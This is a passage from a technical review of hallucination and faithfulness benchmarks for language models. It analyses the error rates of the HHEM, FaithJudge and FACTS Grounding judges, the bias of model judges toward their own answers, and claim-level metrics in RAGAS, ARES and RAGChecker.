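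FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was closer to the human ranking than the HHEM leaderboard's was. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the human labels, and the leaderboard put 16. A random order would reverse about 22 on average. But the comparison favours FaithJudge, because it ranked the models on the same 75 articles as the annotators, while the leaderboard used its whole collection. Some of the 16 reversals may simply reflect models that do better on easy articles than on hard ones.

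### From flags to a hallucination rate

A judge with 84.0% balanced accuracy can still produce a badly misleading hallucination rate. On FaithBench, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries, a sensitivity (also called recall) of 81.3%. It wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faultless summaries, so its specificity, the share of faultless summaries it passed, is 86.7%.

Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, 50 are bad and the judge flags 41 of them. The other 950 are clean, but the judge flags 13.3% of those as well, or 126. The leaderboard would report a rate of 16.7%. The same arithmetic for other true rates gives:

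| True rate | Bad summaries flagged, per 1,000 | Clean summaries flagged, per 1,000 | Rate shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 133 | 13.3% |
| 5% | 41 | 126 | 16.7% |
| 10% | 81 | 120 | 20.1% |
| 42% | 342 | 77 | 41.9% |
| 60% | 488 | 53 | 54.1% |

When a model's true hallucination rate is below about 42%, the judge's false alarms outnumber the errors it misses, so the reported rate is too high. Above that point, the reported rate is too low. The judge also shrinks the differences between models. A model with a true rate of 10% hallucinates twice as often as one with 5%, but their reported rates would be 20.1% and 16.7%. Testing on more articles reduces random error but not these distortions.

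If we know the detector's error rates, we can work backwards. Writing *p* for the true rate:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 16.7%, this is (0.167 + 0.867 − 1) ÷ (0.813 + 0.867 − 1), or 0.034 ÷ 0.680, which is 5%.

The formula is correct, but at low rates its result depends heavily on the specificity. With only 203 clean summaries in the test, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 9% to 18%. The corrected rate would be about 11% if the false-alarm rate were 9%, and below zero if it were 18%.

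A worse problem arises when the judge's error rates were measured on other texts. FaithJudge's own leaderboard uses 72 articles from FaithBench and 439 summaries, questions and business descriptions from RAGTruth. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the published standings, with a hallucination rate of 7.6%. With the error rates in the table, even a perfect model should show 13.3%, and the formula gives Gemini an impossible true rate of minus 8%. So the judge's false-alarm rate on this mix of texts can't be much above 7.6%. FaithBench's articles are unusually hard to judge, and error rates measured on them do not apply to easier ones.

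For the same reason, the jump from 5% to 16.7% poorly describes Vectara's main leaderboard. When HHEM flagged only 0.6% of a model's summaries in 2025, its false-alarm rate on those summaries can hardly have been higher than that. Missed errors were the greater danger. The open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of only 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries, and a detector with that score and almost no false alarms must miss about seven in ten bad summaries. If HHEM behaved like that on the leaderboard, a published rate of 2% would correspond to a true rate of nearly 7%. According to Vectara's page, the leaderboard used the commercial version, which may be better.

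The published rate could be too high or too low, and the only way to find out is to have people read a random sample of the summaries, including both those the detector flagged and those it passed. A company that uses a detector to measure its own assistant needs people to check a random sample of that assistant's answers too, because correcting the estimate with error rates from a public benchmark could make it worse.

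### When detector errors change the ranking

A detector with the same sensitivity and specificity for every model would distort the hallucination rates but still rank the models correctly. In practice, its errors probably depend on how a model writes, which can change the ranking. Suppose a detector catches 80% of summaries with hallucinations from any model. Model A hallucinates in 5% of its summaries and paraphrases freely, so the detector wrongly flags 6% of its clean ones. Model B hallucinates in 7% but stays close to the article's wording, so the detector wrongly flags only 2% of its clean ones. The measured rates are then 9.7% for Model A and 7.5% for Model B, so Model B ranks higher even though it hallucinates more often.

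Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* reports results in which two OpenAI models switched order when the detector changed. Under HHEM-2.1, the reasoning model o1 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-4o, 2.4% against 1.5%. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the summaries using the FACTS instructions, o1 had the lower rate, 1.00% against 1.49%. Each gap amounts to fewer than ten summaries, so chance may explain part of the reversal, but differences of this size were enough to move a model many places on the old leaderboard.

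On the FaithJudge leaderboard, changing the judge affected the models' hallucination rates more than their order. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge their own and one another's responses, 511 from each model. The judges flagged 29, 64 and 94 of o3-mini-high's responses, so its rate ranged from 6% to 18% depending on the judge. All three still ranked Llama 4 Maverick last. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of o3-mini-high's responses and o3-mini-high itself flagged 64, so there is no sign here that a judge favours its own work.

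### Benign additions

Detectors disagree partly over what should count as a hallucination. If an article describes a flood in Lyon and the summary calls Lyon a French city, the addition is true but not in the article. It is a hallucination by the strict definition of faithfulness and breaks the leaderboard's instruction, though few readers would mind. FaithJudge flagged 34 of FaithBench's 84 benign summaries, so such additions sometimes count against a model.

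How much this matters is clearest for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the August 2025 list, the reasoning model R1 had a rate of 14.3% and the ordinary model V3 a rate of 3.9%. For Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much*, human annotators read 50 summaries from each:

| Model | Any hallucination | Only benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
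| DeepSeek V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

R1 had far more summaries with unsupported content, but almost exactly as many with content that could mislead. Vectara warns that how it chose the summaries may have inflated R1's benign share, so the table does not prove that the two models are equally safe. But it does suggest much of R1's high rate on the leaderboard came from harmless additions.

R1's scores also varied much more than V3's, although the medians were nearly the same. Vectara suspects that many of R1's summaries were borderline. If so, R1's hallucination rate depends heavily on the 0.5 cut-off.

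"With HR approval" in the leave answer is an addition of the same type, since many employers do require approval. A model that regularly fills gaps this way may do little damage in news summaries but much more in answers about a staff handbook.

### Vectara's commercial interest

Vectara has a commercial stake in these results. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* explains that HHEM is part of the company's product, where it supplies the "Factual Consistency Score" that customers see. The announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering businesses HHEM and a "Hallucination Corrector", and high published hallucination rates help sell both. Vectara has also included its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, in the ranking, where it came fifth in August 2025. A company that owns both the detector and a ranked model can tune the model to score well on the detector, perhaps unintentionally. Nothing published indicates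 that Vectara did so, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

Vectara deserves credit for making the early leaderboard unusually easy to check. It released the summaries with their source documents and offered an open version of HHEM, so anyone could recheck a result or run a different detector. Its staff also co-wrote the paper that reports HHEM's weak results, which a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to publish.

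The current version is less open. Vectara keeps the new articles private so that developers can't train their models on them, and the detector is a commercial product. That concern about training is reasonable, since the old documents came mostly from a well-known public collection of news stories. But outsiders can no longer check whether a flagged summary was wrong. Vectara could solve most of this by releasing a few hundred summaries after each round, with their articles and human labels, and then retiring them from the test. The labeled summaries would also supply the error rates that the correction formula needs.

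### Summaries and answers

Vectara has always presented the leaderboard as a guide for RAG. In its view, a model in a RAG system summarises search results, so a model that summarises faithfully should also answer faithfully. This is partly convincing, since both tasks require the model to restate a text without adding to it.

But a summariser can choose what to mention. If one paragraph of a contract is confusing, the summary can leave it out, whereas a question about that paragraph forces the model to deal with it. A model that copied a few sentences from each article would even get a perfect score, as Vectara acknowledged from the start. A RAG system also gives the model several passages, some irrelevant, and sometimes none that contains the answer.

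FaithJudge's leaderboard offers a partial test of the claim, because it has the same models write summaries, answer questions and describe businesses from structured data. Each question comes with three web passages. For four of the twelve models in the published table, the shares of flagged responses were:

| Model | Summaries (RAGTruth articles) | Answers to questions | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
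| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 8% | 4% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 12% | 51% |

Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the summaries and the answers is about 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between the summaries and the business descriptions, it is 0.14. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on summaries but much worse on the descriptions. With about 150 responses per task, many of these differences could be due to chance, and the judge's errors add to them. Still, a ranking by summaries seems to be a fair first guess at which models answer questions faithfully from a few passages, but a bad guess for other kinds of source.

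This test also supplies preselected passages with its questions, so it doesn't measure retrieval. The main leaderboard is even less like a workplace assistant, because the model sees one article at a time and the scoring treats that article as correct. A faithful summary of the superseded leave policy would count as flawless. Testing whether a model detects that one policy has replaced another requires putting both versions in its context.

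## FACTS Grounding: language models as judges of answers from one document

FACTS Grounding, a test from Google, gives a model a document and a question or instruction about it, whereas Vectara's leaderboard tests only summaries. General-purpose language models judge the answers. Google has run the same requests with two sets of judges, a year apart. Some models scored 14 points lower with the second set, and others more than 30 points lower.

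### The requests

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a set of 1,719 examples. Outside annotators took documents from the web and wrote a request for each. One document covers robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how they work and what will happen to the people who do the job now. Another covers federal prosecutions over medical marijuana, and the user asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" Other requests ask for a summary or a rewrite. Every example also has an instruction, usually to use only the document.

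The documents are up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, or roughly 24,000 English words. But the mean is 2,500 tokens, or under 2,000 words, so a typical document is only a few pages long. Jacovi and colleagues do not break the scores down by length, so the results are little help in judging how well models handle a long contract.

The annotators avoided requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, and the researchers removed any that remained. This makes failures easier to interpret, because a wrong answer is less likely to come from an arithmetic error. It also makes the test easier than some office work, such as telling an employee who joined in August how much leave is left, which takes a calculation as well as the policy. Because every request can be answered from its document, the test does not measure whether a model can detect that an answer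 is missing.

Google published 860 of the examples and kept 859 private so that developers cannot tune their models to the whole test. The documents were already public, and models have probably trained on many of them. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, and that the test measures whether a model stays within the document even when its training suggests something else. That is a fair defence of the ranking. But as with TRIVIA+, a model may still add facts it remembers, and a single added fact is enough to fail an answer.

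### Two checks on a vague answer

The first version used three judges: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge checks the answer sentence by sentence. Gemini and GPT-4o are prompted to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not in need of support (a greeting, for example), and to quote an excerpt from the document for each "supported" label. Claude is prompted to judge only whether each sentence is accurate. An answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. A judge's score for a model is the share of answers it passes, and the leaderboard averages the three scores.

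A model could do well under this rule by saying very little, so the judges also check whether the answer addresses the request. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, the document is a company's annual financial report and the user asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

The answer makes one claim, which the report supports, so all three judges should pass it on the first check. On this check alone, it would score as high as a careful page of reasons with figures. For the second check, each judge lists the instructions in the request, compares the answer with a baseline answer, and decides whether it has no issues, minor issues or major issues. The answer gives none of the reasons the user asked for, which should be a major issue. The answer is disqualified and counts as a failure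 if all three judges find major issues, but it keeps full marks if two find major issues and the third finds only minor ones.

Requiring all three to agree makes this a weak filter. Jacovi and colleagues tested the second check on 450 answers with human labels, and their error rates imply that 150 of these were evasive. Claude caught 56 of them, Gemini 39 and GPT-4o 29, so the three together can have caught at most 29, or 19%. (The paper doesn't say which error rate belongs to which kind of answer. But if the rates were the other way round, the judges would jointly reject at least 17% of good answers, and disqualification costs no model anything like that much.)

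On the original leaderboard, the second check lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Jacovi and colleagues reasonably wanted to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding, but a model can probably still raise its score slightly by being vague.

### How well the first judges agreed with people

Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompts for the main check by comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels on a private set of answers. For each judge, they tried seven prompts and kept the one with the best macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising good answers and for recognising bad ones. They describe the set as 402 answers, 87% of them grounded, but the error rates they report fit 344 grounded answers and 62 ungrounded ones, so the table uses those numbers.

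| Judge, with its chosen prompt | Ungrounded answers passed (of 62) | Grounded answers failed (of 344) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 (32%) | 59 (17%) | 80.5% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 (45%) | 39 (11%) | 83.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 (56%) | 18 (5%) | 86.9% | 69.2% |
| A judge that passes everything | 62 (100%) | 0 | 84.7% | 50.0% |

Even with the best prompts, the judges passed between about a third and over half of the ungrounded answers. Ordinary accuracy obscures this because grounded answers outnumber ungrounded ones by more than five to one. A judge that passed every answer would be more accurate than Claude or GPT-4o, and if 87% of the answers were grounded, as stated, it would also match Gemini. Gemini has the highest accuracy of the three because it seldom fails a grounded answer, although it passes the most ungrounded ones.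 Balanced accuracy ranks the three judges in the opposite order.

With one of the rejected prompts, GPT-4o passed 61 of the 62 ungrounded answers, yet its accuracy rose to 83.7%. Its macro-F1 fell from 69.7 to 47.0, so the researchers were right to select prompts by macro-F1. Across the seven prompts, the share of ungrounded answers GPT-4o passed ranged from 18% to 98%. The wording of a judge's instructions can therefore matter more than the choice of judge. The reported error rates are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the prompts and to measure the error rates.

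Averaging three judges does not cancel these errors, because all three tend to be lenient. On average, they passed 45% of the ungrounded answers and failed 11% of the grounded ones. If those rates held for every model being judged, a true lead of 20 points would appear on the leaderboard as about nine points.

### The second set of judges

When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the leaderboard, the top score was 83.6%. By mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 87.8%. Google introduced version 2 in December 2025. Cheng and colleagues kept the requests, replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and made small changes to the judges' prompt. They then compared the old and new judges on 320 human-labeled answers. Their precision and recall figures are consistent with 252 of these answers being grounded and 68 ungrounded.

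| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed (of 68) | Grounded answers failed (of 252) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (new) | 22 (32%) | 69 (27%) | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 35 (51%) | 42 (17%) | 75.9% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o (old) | 48 (71%) | 29 (12%) | 75.9% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 58 (85%) | 3 (1%) | 80.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 49 (72%) | 54 (21%) | 67.8% | 53.3% |
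| A judge that passes everything | 68 (100%) | 0 | 78.8% | 50.0% |

The new judges are an improvement because they catch many more of the bad answers, but they are still not very good. GPT-5 fails more than a quarter of the good answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passes half of the bad ones. The selected judges also scored only slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt, with macro-F1 scores of 65.3 and 65.2 against 64.9. With only 68 bad answers in the set, a few different verdicts could have changed the selection.

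The old judges did much worse here than in their own validation. GPT-4o passed 71% of the ungrounded answers in the second set, compared with 32% in the first. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss why. The newer answers may contain subtler errors, and choosing the best of seven prompts improved the first figures. Error rates measured on one set of answers again did not hold for another, so a company that relies on an LLM judge should repeat the comparison with human labels whenever it changes the model that writes the answers.

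The effect on the leaderboard was large. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists scores from the middle of that year, before the judges changed:

| Model | Old judges, mid-2025 | New judges, December 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 74.2% | −13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 69.9% | −15.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.1% | 56.1% | −23.0 |
| o3 | 69.9% | 36.2% | −33.7 |
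| o4-mini | 62.1% | 29.3% | −32.8 |

The requests were the same, so most of the change must come from the judges, though some models may also have run at different settings. These five models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between their scores changed. o3 was 18 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro under the old judges and 38 points behind under the new ones.

Among the other models in the December list, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, with margins of error of about two points. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, listed GPT-5.2 first, with 76.2%, as of 25 March 2026. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

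The share of failed answers isn't a hallucination rate, because it includes evasive answers and grounded answers that the judges wrongly failed. On the validation set, the two new judges failed 22% of the grounded answers on average. If that rate held on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, and GPT-5.2 would have almost no room to improve.

The same reasoning fails at the bottom of the list. The judges passed 42% of ungrounded answers on average, so a model that gave only ungrounded answers should score about 42%, but o3 scored 36.2%. Disqualified answers may explain some of the difference. More probably, the judges' error rates vary from one model to another, and the usual correction for detector error doesn't work here, just as it didn't on FaithJudge's leaderboard.

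### FACTS Search

Version 2 came as part of a suite of four tests. In one of the others, FACTS Search, the model gets a question and a search tool, decides what to search for, reads the results and may search again. Every model uses the same search engine, so differences in the scores come from the models. A typical question is which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* is the earliest. The model has to identify the creator, list the films and compare their dates to reach the correct answer, *Grave of the Vampire*.

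People wrote 328 of the 1,884 questions, and software generated the rest from Wikipedia and from Google's database of facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares each reply with a gold answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro came first, with 83.8% correct.

The main score gives a model no more credit for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 69.8% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 22.2%, so it was wrong on about 8%. Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 4.4% and was wrong on about 12%.

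FACTS Search is closer to a RAG system than FACTS Grounding is, but it checks only the final answer. A model that finds nothing useful and answers correctly from memory gets full marks, and when an answer is wrong, readers can't tell whether the search or the reading failed. The researchers also kept only questions whose answers three people thought unlikely to change in the next five years. They therefore don't have to update the gold answers, but the benchmark excludes questions like the one about annual leave, which is hard because its answer has changed.

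### A newer model with a lower score

Gemini 3 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro in two of the four tests and fell behind it in one:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from memory | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| Search | 63.9% | 83.8% |
| Questions about images | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Grounding | 74.2% | 69.0% |

Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), reports that the newer model's error rate was 55% lower on search and 35% lower on questions from memory. It does not mention that the share of failed answers on grounding rose by a fifth, from 25.8% to 31.0%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the five-point increase.

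The drop has several possible explanations. A model with more knowledge may add more of it to its answers, and the judges should fail any addition that the document doesn't support. It may write longer answers, which contain more claims that can fail, or shorter ones, which can lose marks for evasiveness. Or the new judges may make more mistakes about its style of writing. The published results give one figure per model, with no separate scores from the two judges and no count of disqualified answers, so we can't tell which of these explanations are right. But Gemini 3 Pro also did badly on Vectara's newer articles, which were scored with a different detector, so the drop is less likely to be only a quirk of Google's judges.

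The gain on search may also be slightly exaggerated. The researchers who built FACTS Search removed questions that earlier Gemini models could already answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models they used as a filter, came last on the finished test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third from last. This kind of filtering tends to lower the scores of the models used as filters and of closely related models, which makes the next generation look better by comparison.

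Even so, the results are good evidence that a model can get better at recalling and finding facts without getting better at keeping to a document. The scores of OpenAI's models changed even more. GPT-5 scored 69.6% on grounding, GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, and GPT-5.2 was at 76.2% by March, though different reasoning settings may explain part of these differences. A company that upgrades the model behind its assistant cannot assume the answers will become more faithful.

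The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four tests, so it doesn't show how well a model does on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall in December but fourth on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked eighth overall but second on grounding, nearly tied with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For an assistant that answers from supplied documents, the grounding score is more relevant than the overall score.

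### Do judges favour their own family?

Google wrote the test, supplies one of the two judges, and owns Kaggle, the platform that runs it. Google's models came first in both versions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* praises the documentation but recommends caution about the rankings until researchers with no ties to an AI company have repeated the evaluation.

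The concern about the judges has some basis, since Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. That figure alone does not prove bias, because a model that rates its own answers highest may have written the best ones. A better test is whether a judge favors its own answers by more than other judges favor those same answers.

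The first version published each judge's scores, which makes it possible to check whether judges favoured their own answers. Before disqualifications, and averaging the public and private halves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own answers 6.7 points higher than GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o scored its own half a point higher than Claude's. Gemini, whose own answers were not part of this comparison, scored Claude's one point higher than GPT-4o's. Claude and GPT-4o therefore each seem to have favoured their own answers, though this isn't universal, since Tamber and colleagues' results for o3-mini-high showed no such preference. Averaging the three judges reduces Claude's lead to 2.4 points, which removes most of its apparent bias towards itself and leaves a gap small enough to be due to chance.

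Favouritism does not explain why Google's models led the first version. Google's three models would still have taken the top three places if GPT-4o had been the only judge, and two of them would have taken the top two if Claude had been the only judge.

Version 2 is harder to defend on this point. The first version had one judge from each of the three companies whose models it ranked, so each company got a third of its score from its own model. In the second version, Google and OpenAI each supply one of the two judges, and Anthropic and xAI supply none. If each judge adds three points to answers from its own company's models, Google and OpenAI models gain 1.5 points after averaging and the others gain nothing. Cheng and colleagues chose two judges to reduce the bias of any single judge. Averaging can reduce bias between Google and OpenAI, but it leaves both with an advantage over the other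 companies.

An advantage of that size would be too small to matter much here. The best Claude model was seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro and twelve behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had the two lowest scores of all fifteen models, even though one of the two judges was also an OpenAI model. But the size of the preference in version 2 is unknown, because Cheng and colleagues publish only the average of the two judges' scores. Google could settle the question by publishing each judge's scores, as it did for version 1, and by adding a judge from a company with no model in the ranking.

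Such a judge would still not help with mistakes that all the judges share. Only human labels can reveal those mistakes, and the labels for version 2 cover 68 ungrounded answers.

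## RAGAS and RAGChecker: scoring an answer claim by claim

FACTS Grounding passes or fails each answer as a whole. That is enough to rank models, but a developer whose assistant keeps failing also needs to know which claims were wrong and whether the retriever or the model caused the errors. RAGAS and RAGChecker, two open-source tools, score each claim separately. RAGAS needs only the question, the context and the answer. RAGChecker also needs a gold answer, which the makers of the test treat as correct.

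### RAGAS: three scores without a gold answer

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, measure faithfulness with two prompts to a language model. The first prompt contains the question and the answer, and tells the model to write one or more short statements from each sentence of the answer. The second contains the context and the statements. For each statement, the model writes a brief explanation and then decides, yes or no, whether the context supports it. The score is

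faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims.

The leave answer from the first section, "10 days, by 30 June, with HR approval", would score 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, because the superseded policy supports two of its three claims.

RAGAS also scores answer relevance and context relevance. For answer relevance, the model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. The score is the average similarity between the embeddings of those questions and the embedding of the real question. For context relevance, the model picks out the sentences in the context that could help answer the question, and the score is the fraction of the context's sentences that it picks. Neither score depends on whether the answer or the context is true. The outdated leave answer addresses the question directly, and the outdated policy contains the kind of sentence the model would pick out, so both scores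 could be high.

To test the scores, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022 and had ChatGPT write a question about each. ChatGPT then answered every question twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it, and two people chose the more faithful answer in each pair. RAGAS agreed with them 95% of the time. When ChatGPT instead scored each whole answer from 0 to 10, agreement was 72%, which is good evidence that splitting an answer into claims helps. But the pairs were easy to judge, since one answer came from the page and the other was largely a guess about events after the model's training. The result therefore doesn't show that RAGAS can distinguish a faithfulness of 0.85 from one of 0.95. RAGAS agreed with people less often on answer relevance (78%) and context relevance (70%).

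RAGAS was designed to work without a gold answer, but newer tools built on it partly rely on one. *ragR* (2026), an R package, stores a gold answer with every question and reports context precision and context recall alongside faithfulness and answer relevance.

### ARES: correcting the judge with a small labelled set

RAGAS uses the same prompts for every collection of documents and gives no margin of error. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems. A language model writes questions and answers from the organisation's own passages, including some deliberately wrong answers. ARES then trains three small judge models on this material, one each for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. Unlike RAGAS, ARES labels each answer as a whole rather than claim by claim.

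People then label about 150 examples, and a method called prediction-powered inference uses these labels to correct the judges' scores. For a simple pass rate, the correction is

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled answers).

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 5,000 answers. It also passes 90% of 150 labelled answers, but people pass only 84% of those, so the corrected rate is 84%. The labels alone would give the same estimate, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points. If the judge and the people disagree on 15 of the 150 answers, using the judge's verdicts on the other answers narrows the margin modestly, to about 5.0 points. A more accurate judge would narrow it further. The greater benefit is that comparing the judge with people reveals its bias, which is 6 points here.

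On a set of real answers with human labels, ARES came within 2.5 points of the true hallucination rate. Its reported lead over RAGAS, 59.3 points on context relevance and 14.4 on answer relevance, is less informative because Saad-Falcon and colleagues built the systems under test by mixing correct passages and answers with ones from elsewhere in the data. A mismatched answer is easier to spot than a subtle error. The correction also works only if the labelled answers resemble those being scored, so 150 labels collected from an assistant last year may not suit the current version.

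### RAGChecker: the retriever or the model

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) splits both the assistant's answer and the gold answer into claims. A language model then checks whether each claim in the assistant's answer is supported by the gold answer and by the retrieved passages, and whether each claim in the gold answer is supported by the assistant's answer and by the passages. In the table, a claim is "in" a text if the text supports it.

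| Measure | Formula | Part tested |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | answer claims in the gold answer ÷ all answer claims | whole system |
| Recall | gold claims in the answer ÷ all gold claims | whole system |
| Claim recall | gold claims in the passages ÷ all gold claims | retriever |
| Context precision | passages supporting at least one gold claim ÷ all passages | retriever |
| Context utilisation | gold claims in both passages and answer ÷ gold claims in the passages | model |
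| Faithfulness | answer claims in the passages ÷ all answer claims | model |
| Noise sensitivity | answer claims in the passages but not in the gold answer ÷ all answer claims | model |
| Hallucination | answer claims in neither the passages nor the gold answer ÷ all answer claims | model |
| Self-knowledge | answer claims in the gold answer but not in the passages ÷ all answer claims | model |

"Hallucination" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. A correct claim from the model's memory counts as self-knowledge, although it is just as unfaithful.

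The leave question illustrates how the measures locate a fault. The gold answer has two claims, "5 days" and "by 31 March". Suppose the assistant gives the same outdated answer in two situations, one where the retriever found only the old policy and one where it found both versions:

| Measure | Only the old policy retrieved | Both versions retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
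| Faithfulness | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Hallucination | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Claim recall | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Context utilisation | undefined | 0 of 2 |

Faithfulness is 0.67 in both cases. Claim recall shows that the retriever failed in the first case, and context utilisation shows that the model didn't use the right passage in the second. But someone has to write the gold answer and update it when the policy changes. If the gold answer still said "10 days", RAGChecker would score that error as correct.

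Ru and colleagues tested eight systems, combining two retrievers with four models, on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. In the best system, which used GPT-4, the retrieved passages supported 92.9% of the claims, but the gold answers supported only 62.0%. Most of the difference is noise sensitivity, the 32.4% of claims that were in the passages but not in the gold answer. Ru and colleagues call these claims incorrect, which is too harsh, because some must be true details that the gold answer left out, and GPT-4 had written many of the gold answers by expanding short ones. A low precision score can therefore mean that the system said false things or just that it said more than the gold answer.

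A better retriever helped every model but also brought in more of these surplus claims. With GPT-4, replacing keyword search with embedding-based search raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5% and cut hallucination from 8.7% to 5.7%. But surplus claims from passages that also contained part of the gold answer rose from 26.2% to 28.9%.

Annotators read 280 pairs of answers and rated which was better on a five-point scale. Their overall preferences had a correlation of 0.62 with RAGChecker's scores, compared with 0.70 between two annotators and 0.48 for the best competing score. RAGAS faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.08 with the annotators' judgements of correctness.

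The low figure means that a higher faithfulness score barely helped predict which of two answers people considered more correct, though faithfulness isn't meant to measure correctness. RAGChecker also had an advantage, because the annotators saw critiques in which GPT-4 had compared each answer with the gold answer. RAGChecker makes the same comparison, so people who read such critiques will tend to agree with it.

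### One answer, three results

Two tools can label every claim in an answer the same way and still give the answer very different scores, even without a gold answer. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the context supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three.

- If a claim needs support to count as good, the answer scores 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6.
- If only contradictions count against it, the answer scores 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9.
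- If one bad claim is enough to fail an answer, as in FACTS Grounding, it fails.

With no context at all, the same ten claims would score 0 under the support rule and a perfect 1.0 under the contradiction rule.

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 questions about biomedical research. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also judged them, using the DeepEval evaluation library. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval, but rose to 0.978 when the researchers removed the retrieved passages.

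Bal and Puhan's methods section defines faithfulness as support for every claim, but DeepEval only checked that the context didn't contradict the claims. An empty context can't contradict anything, so nearly every claim passed and the faithfulness score was 0.978. The other 2% were presumably judge errors. Bal and Puhan recognise that this score is meaningless and recommend reading faithfulness together with the other scores.

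They still conclude from the scores with retrieval that their instruction to use only the passages suppressed hallucination. The scores can't support that conclusion, because a model could, without lowering its score, have added any number of claims that the passages don't mention. A score of 0.90 under this rule is also less reassuring than it looks, because it means the judge found that about one claim in ten contradicted the passages.

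Faithfulness also barely changed when retrieval got worse. One retrieval method, which favours varied passages over similar ones, lowered contextual recall (how much of the needed information the retriever finds) from 0.887 to 0.775, while faithfulness fell only from 0.897 to 0.893.

Answer relevancy fell to 0.287 when the model was given no passages, which Bal and Puhan take as evidence of how much retrieval helps. But their prompt told the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents were inadequate, and a model that correctly did so would have received a low relevancy score. They describe the replies as generic biomedical text and don't report how many were abstentions.

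Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, keep the three outcomes apart. Faithfulness is the share of claims that the passages support, the hallucination rate is the share that they contradict, and unmentioned claims count towards neither. The answer with ten claims would have a faithfulness of 60% and a hallucination rate of 10%. This is clearer than a single score, provided that nobody quotes the hallucination rate alone. On one set of consumer health questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, the medical models PMC-LLaMA and Med-Qwen2 had almost the same hallucination rate, 6.0% and 6.2%. But the passages supported 82.9% of Med-Qwen2's claims and only 4.0% of PMC-LLaMA's. (Ji and colleagues left PMC-LLaMA out of their main comparison because splitting its answers into claims had worked so badly.)

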